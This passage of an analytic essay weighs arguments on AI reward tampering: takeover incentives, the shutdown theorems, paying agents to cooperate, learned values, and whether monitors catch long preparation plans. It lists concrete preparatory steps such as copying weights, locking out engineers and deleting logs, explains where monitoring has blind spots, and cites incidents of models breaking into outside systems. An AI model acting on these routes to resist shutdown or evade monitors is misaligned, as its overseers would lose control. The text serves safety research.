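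Cohen told Hear This Idea that the agent must take the camera hypothesis seriously and have some way to gain enough power to shut other people out. The first condition is easier to doubt, because it depends on the agent's task and training as well as its ability. On the second, one of the hosts pointed out that large groups of people have tried and failed to take over the world, and Cohen agreed that it is very hard. The agent's planning horizon also matters a great deal. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes reporting rules and production controls specifically for agents that plan over the long term.

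The assumption about rational planning is on the list because Cohen had already designed an agent that violates it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, describes an agent whose reward is a number that someone types at a keyboard in Oxford. An ordinary agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard as an experiment. The pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst forecast among the hypotheses it still finds plausible. One such hypothesis is that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and seizing their keyboard would not satisfy them. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering that hypothesis, it expects little reward from the experiment and never tries it.

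This argument depends on the agent trying to get reward, which the AI researcher Alex Turner and others have disputed. Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. Even if we don't call that observation reward, it arrives through physical equipment that the agent could interfere with. The reply is most convincing for agents that keep learning their goal as they work, and less convincing for a model with fixed weights that never sees a score.

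Cohen thinks that using other AI systems as guards doesn't remove the problem if the guards also want reward. A much stronger agent could offer them maximum reward forever for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two agents of similar strength could share the gains, since a system for deflecting comets would protect both agents' rewards. An agent planning a hack that lasts one day has much less to offer its guards.

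### Good behavior before the takeover

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, compares such an agent to a bear cub that people train with fish. The cub behaves well to get the fish, but the adult bear is strong enough to take it from the trainer's hand.

An AI could make a similar discovery by reasoning alone, even if it never tampered during training because people were watching closely. If it understands how reinforcement learning works, it can reinterpret each of its past successes, whatever the task, as putting a high number in a certain memory location. Writing the number there directly would then count as success at every future task and bring the maximum reward at every step, even when the AI could not do what people asked. Bengio and colleagues regard this as the correct conclusion for the AI to draw from its experience.

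An agent that expects it may later get a chance to tamper with its reward already has a reason to start preparing, and most of that preparation could pass for good behavior. By contrast, an agent that fools a scorer today gives the engineers an example to study, if they notice it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* overstates the case in claiming that the mere possibility of future tampering is enough to create these incentives. Every preparation has some downside, and a remote chance of success may not justify it. But for some preparations the downside is tiny. An agent that earns trust by doing its job well collects its ordinary reward in the meantime, so even a small chance of taking control later could make patience worthwhile. Secretly copying itself to another machine is riskier because discovery could end the plan, so the agent would need better odds to try it.

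The paper calls the assumptions behind this reasoning mild and cites Cohen, Hutter and Osborne for them. Cohen also co-wrote the paper, so the two works are better read as one line of argument than as independent support. Cohen's exceptions, which include chess programs, short-sighted agents and pessimistic agents, also suggest that the assumptions are stronger than "mild" implies.

### Why a maximum reward is not enough

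An agent can still gain after its reward reaches the maximum, because the maximum applies to each step and the agent can get more steps. The warehouse robot's number can't exceed 1, but after writing a 1 into memory, the robot can still gain by receiving that 1 for more steps.

Suppose that after tampering, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, and that each step carries a probability h that something ends the arrangement for good. The expected number of rewarded steps is

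1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = 1/h

If h is 1 in 1,000, the agent can expect 1,000 steps of maximum reward. If it lowers h to 1 in 10,000, it can expect 10,000 steps. The reward per step never rises above 1, but the expected total is ten times as large, and an agent that values all steps equally would give up almost 9,000 units of reward to achieve this. Lowering h by another factor of ten would multiply the total by ten again. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, lowering h from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises the expected total only from about 91 to about 99.

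Cohen gave a more extreme example on Hear This Idea. Suppose an agent has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing to receive maximum reward for the next million years. It would still act to cut that risk to one in ten million. When a host objected that this must have some downside, Cohen replied that people intuitively feel that spending energy is bad, but it is unclear how anyone would build this into an agent. Having the agent maximize its average reward over all time instead of the sum would not help either. Near-certainty would, however, lead the agent to avoid steps that nobody has tried before, such as taking its own computer apart, because they might go wrong.

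A limit on total reward is more promising than a limit on reward per step. If an agent can collect at most 1,000 units of reward and knows that it has collected them, it has nothing left to protect. Until then, it has a motive to reduce the risk of losing the rest. If it collects one unit per step, its chance of collecting all 1,000 is about 37 percent when the risk is 1 in 1,000 per step, and about 90 percent when the risk is 1 in 10,000.

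A limit on total reward can fail to prevent tampering even when honest work would earn more reward. This happened with the badly trained agents in both tasks tried in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. Those agents tampered by mistake, so the result does not show that a rational agent would guard a limited reward.

### What is provable about shutdown

The argument for resisting shutdown has a more rigorous basis than that for most of the other preparations. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents with a shutdown button. The theorems concern goals in general and do not depend on reward tampering. In the basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed.

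The first theorem says that an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the press, and that one that prefers to shut down will try to cause it. Most of its conditions are modest requirements of consistent choice:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
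- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it prefers.
- It does not care how probability is divided among outcomes it finds equally good.
- It does not mind the act of interfering with the button in itself.

The setting also makes interference free, which is unrealistic.

The second theorem makes it unlikely that a useful agent with complete preferences would have no preference about shutdown. If useful agents had no such preference, the first theorem would not matter much. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two prospects, it either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. In Thornley's example, an agent whose job is to discover facts may have a short run or a long one. In either, it may discover from zero to five facts, and it always prefers more to fewer. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can be indifferent about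 at most 6. It therefore has a preference about at least 30, and interfering with the button would often make the run it prefers more likely.

The third theorem drops the assumption that the agent can interfere without giving anything up. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which takes very little patience. Thornley shows that it would then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents would give up more. The theorem again requires that the agent's preferences be complete and consistent, and that they depend only on how well it does at each step and when shutdown comes.

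An agent that expects a reward of 1 at every step, and counts shutdown as zero from then on, prefers to keep running. The patience that would lead it to prepare for tampering would also make it willing to give up some reward now to protect itself from shutdown. But we cannot tell from the theorems whether the reward it would actually have to give up is small enough. Thornley suggests that impatient agents could be safe if people ensure that interfering with shutdown requires giving up more than the agents would accept, but warns that impatience also makes them less useful.

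*The Veto Variable* reaches a similar conclusion about human override in general. An agent with a settled goal may lose something because people can overrule it, but it has an incentive to weaken their power only if it gains more than it gives up by doing so. The easiest way might be to make itself indispensable or to influence the people in charge, without using force. This is the best reply to the objection that guarding a reward would take too many resources. Fortifying a camera would take a great many, but an agent that its owners don't want to switch off may need less fortification.

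Designers could also try to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, which would break one of the first theorem's conditions. Thornley doubts that this alone would be enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training, and still create a decoy button or argue people out of pressing the real one. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large opportunity. Thornley is instead exploring ways to train agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent could lack any preference between a shorter run and a longer one, but still prefer to do well in a run of any given length. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that its own argument does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences either.

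### Paying the agent to cooperate

If a reward-seeker wants only a high number, the people who run the reward process can supply one very easily. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes doing this. It focuses on an AI that mostly wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but whose drive to score well makes its safety research sloppy. Satisfying that drive might let the AI focus on doing the research well. To decide how much reward to offer, developers would look for the amount at which the AI is indifferent between a guaranteed reward for cooperating and a risky gamble on the outcome it wants.

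Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* builds on the idea. Developers would give a model a relatively safe motive that is compatible with reward hacking, so that rewarding a hack in training would strengthen that motive instead of a more dangerous one. They would then satisfy the motive when the model is in use.

Whether extra reward can persuade the agent to cooperate depends on how much the agent values future reward. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step, and people can raise this to 1 by offering extra reward for cooperation. With or without the extra reward, the arrangement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending at each step. A successful takeover earns 1 per step and lowers that chance to 1 in 10,000, while a failed one leaves the agent with nothing.

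| What the agent counts | Reward for cooperating | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total after a successful takeover | Takeover pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All future steps | 0.5 per step | 500 | 10,000 | 5 percent |
| All future steps | 1 per step | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 percent |
| The next 100 steps | 0.5 per step | 48 | 99.5 | 48 percent |
| The next 100 steps | 1 per step | 95 | 99.5 | 96 percent |

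Offering the agents more reward doubles the chance of success each one needs before it would attempt a takeover. The agent that counts 100 steps now needs to be almost certain of success, but the agent that counts every step would still make an attempt with an 11 percent chance. People can't raise the offer further because the maximum reward is 1.

The proposal therefore suits agents with short-term aims, and several writers expect reward-seekers to be like this. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood, describes AIs that aim to do well in training and evaluations as safer in many ways than schemers, which would plot against their developers, but still a substantial concern. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that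 the misaligned preferences of such AIs are probably shorter-term and take fewer resources to satisfy. These are all predictions about what training will produce rather than measurements.

A reward-seeker with long-term aims would want its reward to be more secure, since people already give it the maximum. If people could reduce the risk of this arrangement ending to 1 in 10,000 per step, the agent would gain nothing from a takeover. But much of that risk comes from people's freedom to correct the agent, retrain it or switch it off. To reassure the agent completely, they would have to give up that freedom, which it would otherwise try to take from them.

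## The case that learned values would stop a tampering plan

Cohen's argument and the proposals for compensating an agent for cooperation both assume an agent that wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training by reward will probably not produce an agent whose main aim is reward. In his view, training makes an agent care about what it was doing when it was rewarded, which gives it a reason to leave the reward process alone.

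### How reward shapes what an agent cares about

Suppose you eat pizza with friends and the taste triggers reward in your brain. Your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the shop is nearby" or "an evening with friends would be fun." This process doesn't create a thought about reward. If you had already been thinking that pizza would activate your reward circuitry, your brain would have strengthened that thought too, and over many repetitions you might come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this path to wireheading exists but doesn't expect it to be the usual one.

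Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Before each press, the robot has mostly been recognizing trash and reaching for it, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot becomes capable enough to learn that the button changes its weights, and it considers pressing the button itself. It can foresee that doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, and that it would end up pressing buttons while the trash piled up. A robot that judges plans by how much trash they clear will reject this one. Everitt and colleagues had to design their current-reward agents to reason this way, but Turner expects training to produce the same refusal without anyone building it in.

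The same reasoning applies to most things an agent might care about. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead, since someone who cares about dogs doesn't want to become a person who cares only about an electrode.

*Reward is not the optimization target* counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Turner expects capable agents to have some weaker interest in reward alongside their main values. He guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

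The argument also depends on what happens early in training. If the robot bumps into the button before it can foresee the consequences, training will strengthen button-pressing as it would any other rewarded behavior. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it does.

Some textbook theorems prove that certain learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward, assuming that the agent explores thoroughly. Under that assumption, the agent would eventually cross the world to get a drug that brought enormous reward. The theorems don't refute the argument above, because a real robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner agrees that AIXI, the idealized agent that Ring and Orseau started from, would kill people and wirehead forever, but doubts that real training produces anything close to AIXI.

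### Which training methods the argument covers

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which includes the widely used algorithms PPO and REINFORCE. Policy-gradient training directly adjusts a network's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. "Model-free" means that the training algorithm has no separate component for predicting the results of actions.

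Even within this setting, a network can learn to follow reward. Suppose it has to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. If the network receives its recent rewards as input, policy-gradient training can teach it to switch levers after a few failures. It will keep doing this after training ends and its weights are fixed. A network that never observes its reward can't learn to do this, so Turner's argument is stronger in that case. Deployed language models usually don't observe a reward, but they often see whether their code passed a test, which is close enough to make the lever example relevant.

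### Agents that plan with a model of the world

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argues that an agent that works out the consequences of its plans would discover that it could tamper with its reward, but would not necessarily want to.

Byrnes divides such an agent into two parts. A planner predicts where each plan would lead and picks the one it finds most desirable. A separate process, which Byrnes calls a little demon, edits the planner's desires when they don't match the reward. If the planner values an event at 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the value of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. The planner can't query the reward function about an event it has only imagined, so it has to learn from experience what is rewarding.

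This planner could know that writing a 1 into memory would produce the maximum reward and still find the idea unattractive. Similarly, someone who has only read about cocaine can fully believe that it causes intense pleasure and feel no pull toward it. The first dose changes the person's desires, and they then judge every later plan by the new ones.

Desires that form early tend to last. A child learns that candy is good, and only years later learns that certain brain signals accompany the good feeling. By then the child already expects the reward from candy. The learning process changes desires only when a reward is surprising, so it doesn't create a new desire for the signals themselves. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers".

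Byrnes thinks the result would often be a weak drive to wirehead, meaning that the agent would like more reward if everything else stayed the same. A strong drive would make reward the only thing the agent cared about. A weak drive is much more worrying for durable tampering than for a quick hack. Suppose the robot values each day of clearing trash at 1 and each day of extra reward at 0.01. It won't give up a day's work for a hack that lasts a day. But if 50 days of preparation would let it clear trash and collect extra reward for the next 10,000 days, the extra reward would be worth 100 to it and the lost work only 50. The robot would then need some other value, such as an aversion to deceiving people, to refuse.

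One commenter on Turner's essay objected that an agent able to predict how reward will change it can also predict the reward, and will go after it. Byrnes's model partly answers this, because predicting high reward doesn't by itself make the planner want it. Still, the planner's desires began as a network trained to estimate reward, and nobody can be sure how such a network will value a situation it has never encountered. It might assign a high value to a full trash can, or to anything that increases the reward. Byrnes hasn't ruled out the second, worse outcome. In Byrnes's *Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs*, a debate between an imagined optimist and pessimist, the pessimist expects AIs to scheme because they want reward itself or want to force people to provide it.

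In Byrnes's model, the order of events matters. An agent that prepares for a year and tampers only at the end has to approve every preparatory step using desires that direct reward has never changed. If it finds a small hack by accident first, the demon can change its desires before the long preparation begins.

### Whether a longer plan gives more chances to refuse

The effect of length depends on how the agent judges its plans. Suppose it considers each step separately, and its aversion to deceiving people gives it a 2 percent chance of rejecting any one of them. If a single rejection ends the plan and the judgments are independent, the chance that it completes n steps is

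0.98ⁿ

If a model's learned values gave it an independent 2 percent chance of abandoning a tampering plan at each step, it would almost certainly carry out a one-step hack but would have only a 13 percent chance of finishing a 100-step plan.

If the agent instead judges the whole plan only once, at the start, the same 2 percent chance of rejection means it goes ahead 98 percent of the time, whether the plan has one step or a thousand. It may still reject durable tampering more often than a quick hack because durable tampering involves worse actions. For example, it might have a 20 percent chance of rejecting a one-minute trick and a 60 percent chance of rejecting a year of lies, however many steps that year is divided into.

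An agent might also judge each step only by how it looks at the time. Asking for access, saving a backup and renting a server can all look like ordinary work, so an agent that sees nothing wrong with any of 100 such steps will complete them all. If three of the steps look bad (for example, deleting a log, lying to an engineer and disabling an off switch) and the agent has a 30 percent chance of rejecting each, it will complete the plan 34 percent of the time, because it never rejects the other 97.

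| How the agent judges the plan | Chance of completing 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately, with a 2 percent chance of rejection | 98 percent | 82 percent | 13 percent |
| The whole plan once, with a 2 percent chance of rejection | 98 percent | 98 percent | 98 percent |
| Each step by its immediate look, and all look harmless | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
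| Each step separately, but half of agents never object and half have a 4 percent chance of rejecting each step | 98 percent | 83 percent | 51 percent |

The last row shows how much the 13 percent depends on independence. The same network makes all of an agent's judgments, so an agent that didn't object to the first lie probably won't object to the fiftieth. If half the agents a training method might produce have no objection to deception, the chance of completion stays at or above 50 percent however long the plan is.

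A rejection also has to end the plan. If the agent refuses a step one day but keeps the passwords it has already collected and tries again the next, it will need only about 102 attempts to complete 100 steps. Rejections would matter much more if they led the agent to give the passwords back or tell someone what it had done. An agent can also recognize wrongdoing and continue anyway, as agents did in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

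Repeated opportunities make a quick hack more likely. An agent that refuses 98 percent of the time but gets 100 separate chances to fool a scorer has an 87 percent chance of doing so at least once. A quick hack takes only one lapse, but a long plan requires the agent to keep agreeing to it or be able to resume it after stopping. This is the best reason to think that learned values protect better against durable tampering than against quick hacks.

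Shard theory, which Turner developed with the researcher Quintin Pope, treats an agent's values as many separate drives, or "shards", that past reward built and particular situations activate. A plan lasting months would pass through many situations and so activate many shards, but a shard that opposes lying might stay inactive during every step that involves no lie. Byrnes similarly expects that an agent may find the same action desirable or undesirable depending on how it thinks about it. An agent might be happy to "free up disk space" but unwilling to "destroy the evidence", even if both mean deleting the same file.

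An agent that planned the whole scheme would find it hard to see only the harmless description of a step, because it chose the step for what it would lead to. It is more plausible that an agent would judge a step by its immediate appearance if several agents share the work and each receives only its own instructions.

Long preparation could also weaken the agent's objections if training continues. Suppose the robot clears trash well to earn the trust it needs to seize the button later. A person sees the clean floor and presses the button, and by Turner's account the reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the work, including the thought of seizing the button. After a hundred days of this, the robot might be more committed to its plan than it was at the start.

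### Rats, patients and addicts

The most famous animals to stimulate their own brains were given the means by an experimenter and did not seek it out. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) recounts how Olds, who was new to the surgery, put the electrode in the wrong part of a rat's brain. He then turned on the current whenever the rat was in a particular spot on a tabletop, and it kept going back there. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan review from the 1960s, adds that the experimenter had more or less expected the current to put the animal off.

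NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the published experiment that followed. For three hours, rats could press a lever to send current through an electrode in their brains, and then for half an hour the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner compared the share of time the rats spent pressing in each period. They judged that current delivered to a region called the septal area controlled behavior possibly more strongly than any reward previously used on animals. According to the Michigan review, later rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus pressed up to 10,000 times an hour and stopped only when exhausted. Those with electrodes in the olfactory cortex pressed about 500 times an hour and usually stopped once they had had enough.

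These experiments show how strongly direct reward can control an animal that has already experienced it. They can't test Turner's claim about refusal, because a rat can't foresee what an electrode will do to it.

A human patient could have more insight. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but she soon found that it also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report's account of what followed. At worst, she used the stimulator all day, neglected her family and personal hygiene, and developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged others to limit her access, but each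 time she soon demanded the stimulator back.

Her pleas suggest that she still had values opposed to what she was doing, but that they could restrain her only briefly. The compulsion came after exposure, as Byrnes's model would predict. But she does not seem to have built up the resources or protections that durable tampering would require, and during the last two years of compulsive use she was almost completely inactive.

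Exposure doesn't always have such drastic effects. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients with implants for that condition. Seven had phases of unusually high mood and energy, lasting about two days, after a change in the device's settings. Two of them found these phases a bit too much, but most enjoyed them and wished they had lasted longer. That wish is closer to Byrnes's weak drive than to the woman's compulsion.

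People addicted to drugs are a better comparison for the preparation phase. To keep a drug available, they may save money, keep several suppliers, hide a reserve, and lie to relatives and doctors for months. They can therefore plan patiently for future reward, though this planning usually begins after the drug has changed what they want.

First-time drug use is less favorable to Turner's argument. Many people know that a drug is addictive and try it anyway, because they are curious, their friends are taking it or they are in pain. Some of the values they already have favor the first dose. Few people seek out brain electrodes, but this is weak evidence for Turner's argument, since getting one requires dangerous surgery that hardly any doctor would perform just to give a patient pleasure.

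Pleasure may also be the wrong thing to compare with an AI's reward. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that the size of the dopamine surge a drug causes is a poor guide to how much people say they like the drug but tracks how much more of it they want. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a 1963 study of two patients, found that the patients would stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. These results fit Turner's description of reward as something that strengthens behavior, whether or not anyone enjoys it.

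When an AI fools a grader during training and receives a high reward for it, training might strengthen a very specific habit, such as editing a certain kind of test file. It might also strengthen a more general interest in whatever raises the score, which could later lead the AI to prepare for durable tampering.

### Selection for reward

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Turner's essay that training searches for policies that score well. A system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score higher by picking the actions it expects to bring reward than by simply trying to complete the task. Christiano therefore usually expects training to favor reward-seeking over time.

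Turner had already replied that selecting for something does not guarantee an agent that aims at it. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet people mostly care about other things. Turner had also argued that training never selects for reward alone. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things just as strongly as for getting reward.

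Christiano considers the comparison with people weak evidence, because human brains do much besides search for ways to get reward. The red-object reply works only while reward and the goal match perfectly. Byrnes suggested in the same discussion that they may match well enough in the first few examples for the agent to start wanting to do the task. Once it understands its situation, it might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, found this less plausible when small mismatches are always present. An AI trained on human ratings, for instance, can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes answered that other features of training, such as a preference for simpler networks, might outweigh a slight advantage in reward.

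Finnveden's objection is strong, but it supports some kinds of reward-seeking more than others. If flattering the rater raises reward by 1 percent on every task, training has thousands of chances to strengthen flattery. Seizing the reward process would raise reward far more, but training can't strengthen that behavior until the agent has done it. Selection is therefore a good reason to expect agents to attend closely to graders. Durable tampering would follow only if that attention developed into a general desire for reward that extended to opportunities the agent has never had.

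### Models that already understand reward

The trash robot starts out knowing nothing about reward, and it already cares about trash when it learns about the button. Language models, by contrast, learn about reward before any training by reward, from textbooks on reinforcement learning, stories about addicts and arguments about wireheading. Turner acknowledged that starting from such a model changes which computations reward can strengthen, but had not yet tried to analyze the effect.

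During a coding task, a model that has learned about graders may think about what the grader will check. If this helps it pass, training will reinforce this thinking along with the coding skills. Training on varied tasks makes the problem worse, because what a model learns from solving mazes is of little use for writing sonnets, whereas thinking about the grader helps with both. Turner also raised this possibility, but replied that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the activities it rewards.

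A model can know about reward without wanting it, just as a person can know about cocaine without wanting it. Pretraining also exposes the model to a lot of writing about honesty, loyalty and the misery of addiction, so it may have objections to tampering as well as ideas for it. Which has more influence depends on what the model was thinking when it received rewards, an empirical question that Turner's argument can't settle.

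### Seizing the button to protect the trash

An agent that doesn't want reward may still want control of the reward process. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Pope remarks that the robot would probably want control of its reward button to keep anyone from changing its values in ways it would reject. He classed this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

Turner's robot refuses to press the button because doing so would change its values. But a person pressing the button can also change those values, so the robot has a motive to take the button away, or at least to make sure nobody uses it to train an interest in something other than trash. Byrnes expects the planner to sabotage the demon by default as soon as it can, for the same reason.

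Like the change-aware agent that protects its reward function, this robot could refuse to tamper for reward and still do much of the same preparation. If its owners had permanently stopped retraining it, it would no longer have this motive.

If training had given the agent an aversion to deceiving people or resisting correction, that aversion could stop this plan too. Byrnes thinks an agent could also come to like and endorse the process that edits its desires. To achieve this, designers might need to choose the rewards very precisely, or use tools to find the relevant concept inside the network and set its value by hand.

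How much people mind such editing depends on what would change. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if a process in the brain gradually ended a parent's love for their children. A robot might likewise let an engineer change how it sorts bottles but resist being made to stop caring about trash. Its owners would most need its cooperation if it turned out to have learned to care about the wrong thing.

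## The case that preparation exposes the plan

A one-step hack may leave only a single line in a log, but durable tampering requires computers, accounts, money and protection. To get them, an agent would have to deal with people and systems that keep records. The hopeful view is that these contacts would expose the plan before the agent was ready. This could happen even if the agent had no scruples, so the view does not depend on Turner being right about learned values.

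### The records that preparation leaves

For the warehouse robot, the records might look like this.

| What the robot needs | Record it creates | Innocent reason for the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Write access to the counting program | A password request | The program has a fault that the robot is supposed to fix |
| A second computer | An account with a hosting company and a monthly bill | The owners want a backup |
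| Money for electricity and parts | Payments that match no order | Someone filed the order in the wrong place |
| Protection from repair | A change in permissions that locks out an engineer | A routine security update |
| Protection from shutdown | A copy of the robot's weights on another machine | The owners are moving to new hardware |

The robot does not control all of these records. The hosting company has its own copy of the bill, and the engineer remembers being locked out. The records are also more suspicious together. A password request means little by itself, but an investigator who also finds the bill and the changed permissions has good reason to look further.

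A long plan also gives a robot's owners more time to discover it. If the robot needs a year to prepare, owners who discover the plan after six months can still stop it, whereas a quick hack would have earned the robot its reward long before then. The owners can then take back its passwords, close its accounts, retrain it and look for the same signs in other robots.

Searches of old records do uncover incidents, though sometimes slowly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until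 August. These incidents involved hacking during a test, not reward tampering, but an agent with a long plan could make a lot of progress in seven months.

### The chance of being noticed

Suppose that each preparatory step has a probability d of being the one that someone notices, and that the steps are independent. By the same arithmetic as for an agent's own refusals, it gets through n steps unnoticed with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The chance that someone notices the plan within n steps is therefore

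1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If d is 2 percent, the chance of discovery is 2 percent for a one-step hack, 64 percent for a 50-step plan, and 98 percent for a 200-step plan. Even a monitor that misses 49 out of every 50 suspicious acts would therefore expose nearly every 200-step plan.

| Chance of being noticed per step | 1 step | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 92 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
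| 2 percent | 2 percent | 64 percent | 98 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent | 22 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 18 percent |

Caution doesn't necessarily help the agent, because making each step less noticeable may require more steps. When d, the chance of discovery at each step, is small, the overall chance depends almost entirely on d multiplied by n, the number of steps. If the agent takes 500 steps at 0.2 percent instead of 50 steps at 2 percent, its overall chance of discovery stays at about 63 percent.

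Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses similar reasoning to claim that the company would probably mitigate most kinds of reversible catastrophic threat from models it uses internally. It argues that a model inclined to do harm would probably try more than once, that many of its attempts would happen where the company monitors, that monitoring would probably catch at least one, and that staff would then deal with the problem. This argument counts repeated attempts instead of the steps of a single plan, but the arithmetic is the same. The company argues separately about irreversible threats, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers, because catching the second attempt doesn't help if the first succeeded.

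### Plans that the monitor never recognizes

The 98 percent figure depends on each step giving the monitor an independent chance to detect the plan. In practice the same monitor usually checks every step, and if it treats a new server as ordinary on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday.

Suppose that 30 percent of plans are of a kind the monitor never recognizes, while the rest have a 2 percent chance of discovery at each step. The chance of noticing a plan is then

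0.7 × [1 − (1 − d)ⁿ]

For 200 steps, this gives a 69 percent chance of detection instead of 98 percent, and the chance never exceeds 70 percent, however long the plan is. Out of 1,000 such plans, all 300 unrecognizable ones would reach step 200, along with about 12 of the 700 recognizable ones. So the monitor could never have caught about 96 percent of the plans that survive. A long period without alarms is good evidence that nobody is carrying out a recognizable plan, but almost no evidence about whether anyone is carrying out an unrecognizable one.

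The 30 percent is an illustration, and the real share is very hard to measure. Developers can test a monitor on examples of misbehavior they already know about, but they mostly learn about the other 70 percent this way. REALab's detector, for example, worked well until the researchers trained an agent against it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether the models have simply learned in training to do well on them.

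Some activity may not reach a monitor. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026. It estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

A few large gaps in monitoring are much worse than many small ones that add up to the same amount of traffic. Take the lower figure, and suppose that a monitored step has a 2 percent chance of discovery. If the unmonitored quarter is scattered at random across every agent's work, the average chance per step falls to 1.5 percent, and a 200-step plan still has a 95 percent chance of discovery. If instead a quarter of all plans take place entirely out of view, the chance is only 74 percent.

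### False alarms

Preparation is presumably rare, which makes alarms hard to interpret. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 involves preparation for tampering, and that a monitor flags 95 percent of those runs and 1 percent of all the others. In a million runs, the monitor would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that involve preparation and wrongly flag 9,999 of the other 999,900. Fewer than 1 percent of the 10,094 alarms would be correct.

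The monitor in this example is still very informative, because an alarm raises the chance that a run is a real case from 0.01 percent to 0.94 percent. But a reviewer has to read about 106 flagged runs to find one real case, and someone who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may not read the next run carefully.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Suppose another reviewer with the same error rates reads only the flagged runs. That would leave about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms, so almost half of the runs still flagged would be real cases. The improvement is smaller if both reviewers find the same things suspicious. They would both flag an innocent run that needed an unusual password and miss a dangerous run that looked like a routine backup.

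Long tasks make this worse, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps, just as the chance of noticing a plan does. If each step of honest work has a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm, an honest job with 200 steps will set off at least one 87 percent of the time. If each preparatory step has a 2 percent chance, a 200-step plan will do so 98 percent of the time. A single alarm barely distinguishes the two, so reviewers would have to count the alarms (about two for the average honest job and four for the average plan) or look at what caused them. The length of a plan exposes it only to the extent that its steps look different from ordinary work.

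After the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search for others to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The first pass mostly wasn't looking for misbehavior, so these numbers don't give a false-alarm rate. They do show how much sorting it can take to find something in a record. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work. AI reviewers make such a search possible, but its results are only as reliable as those reviewers.

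### From an alert to a response

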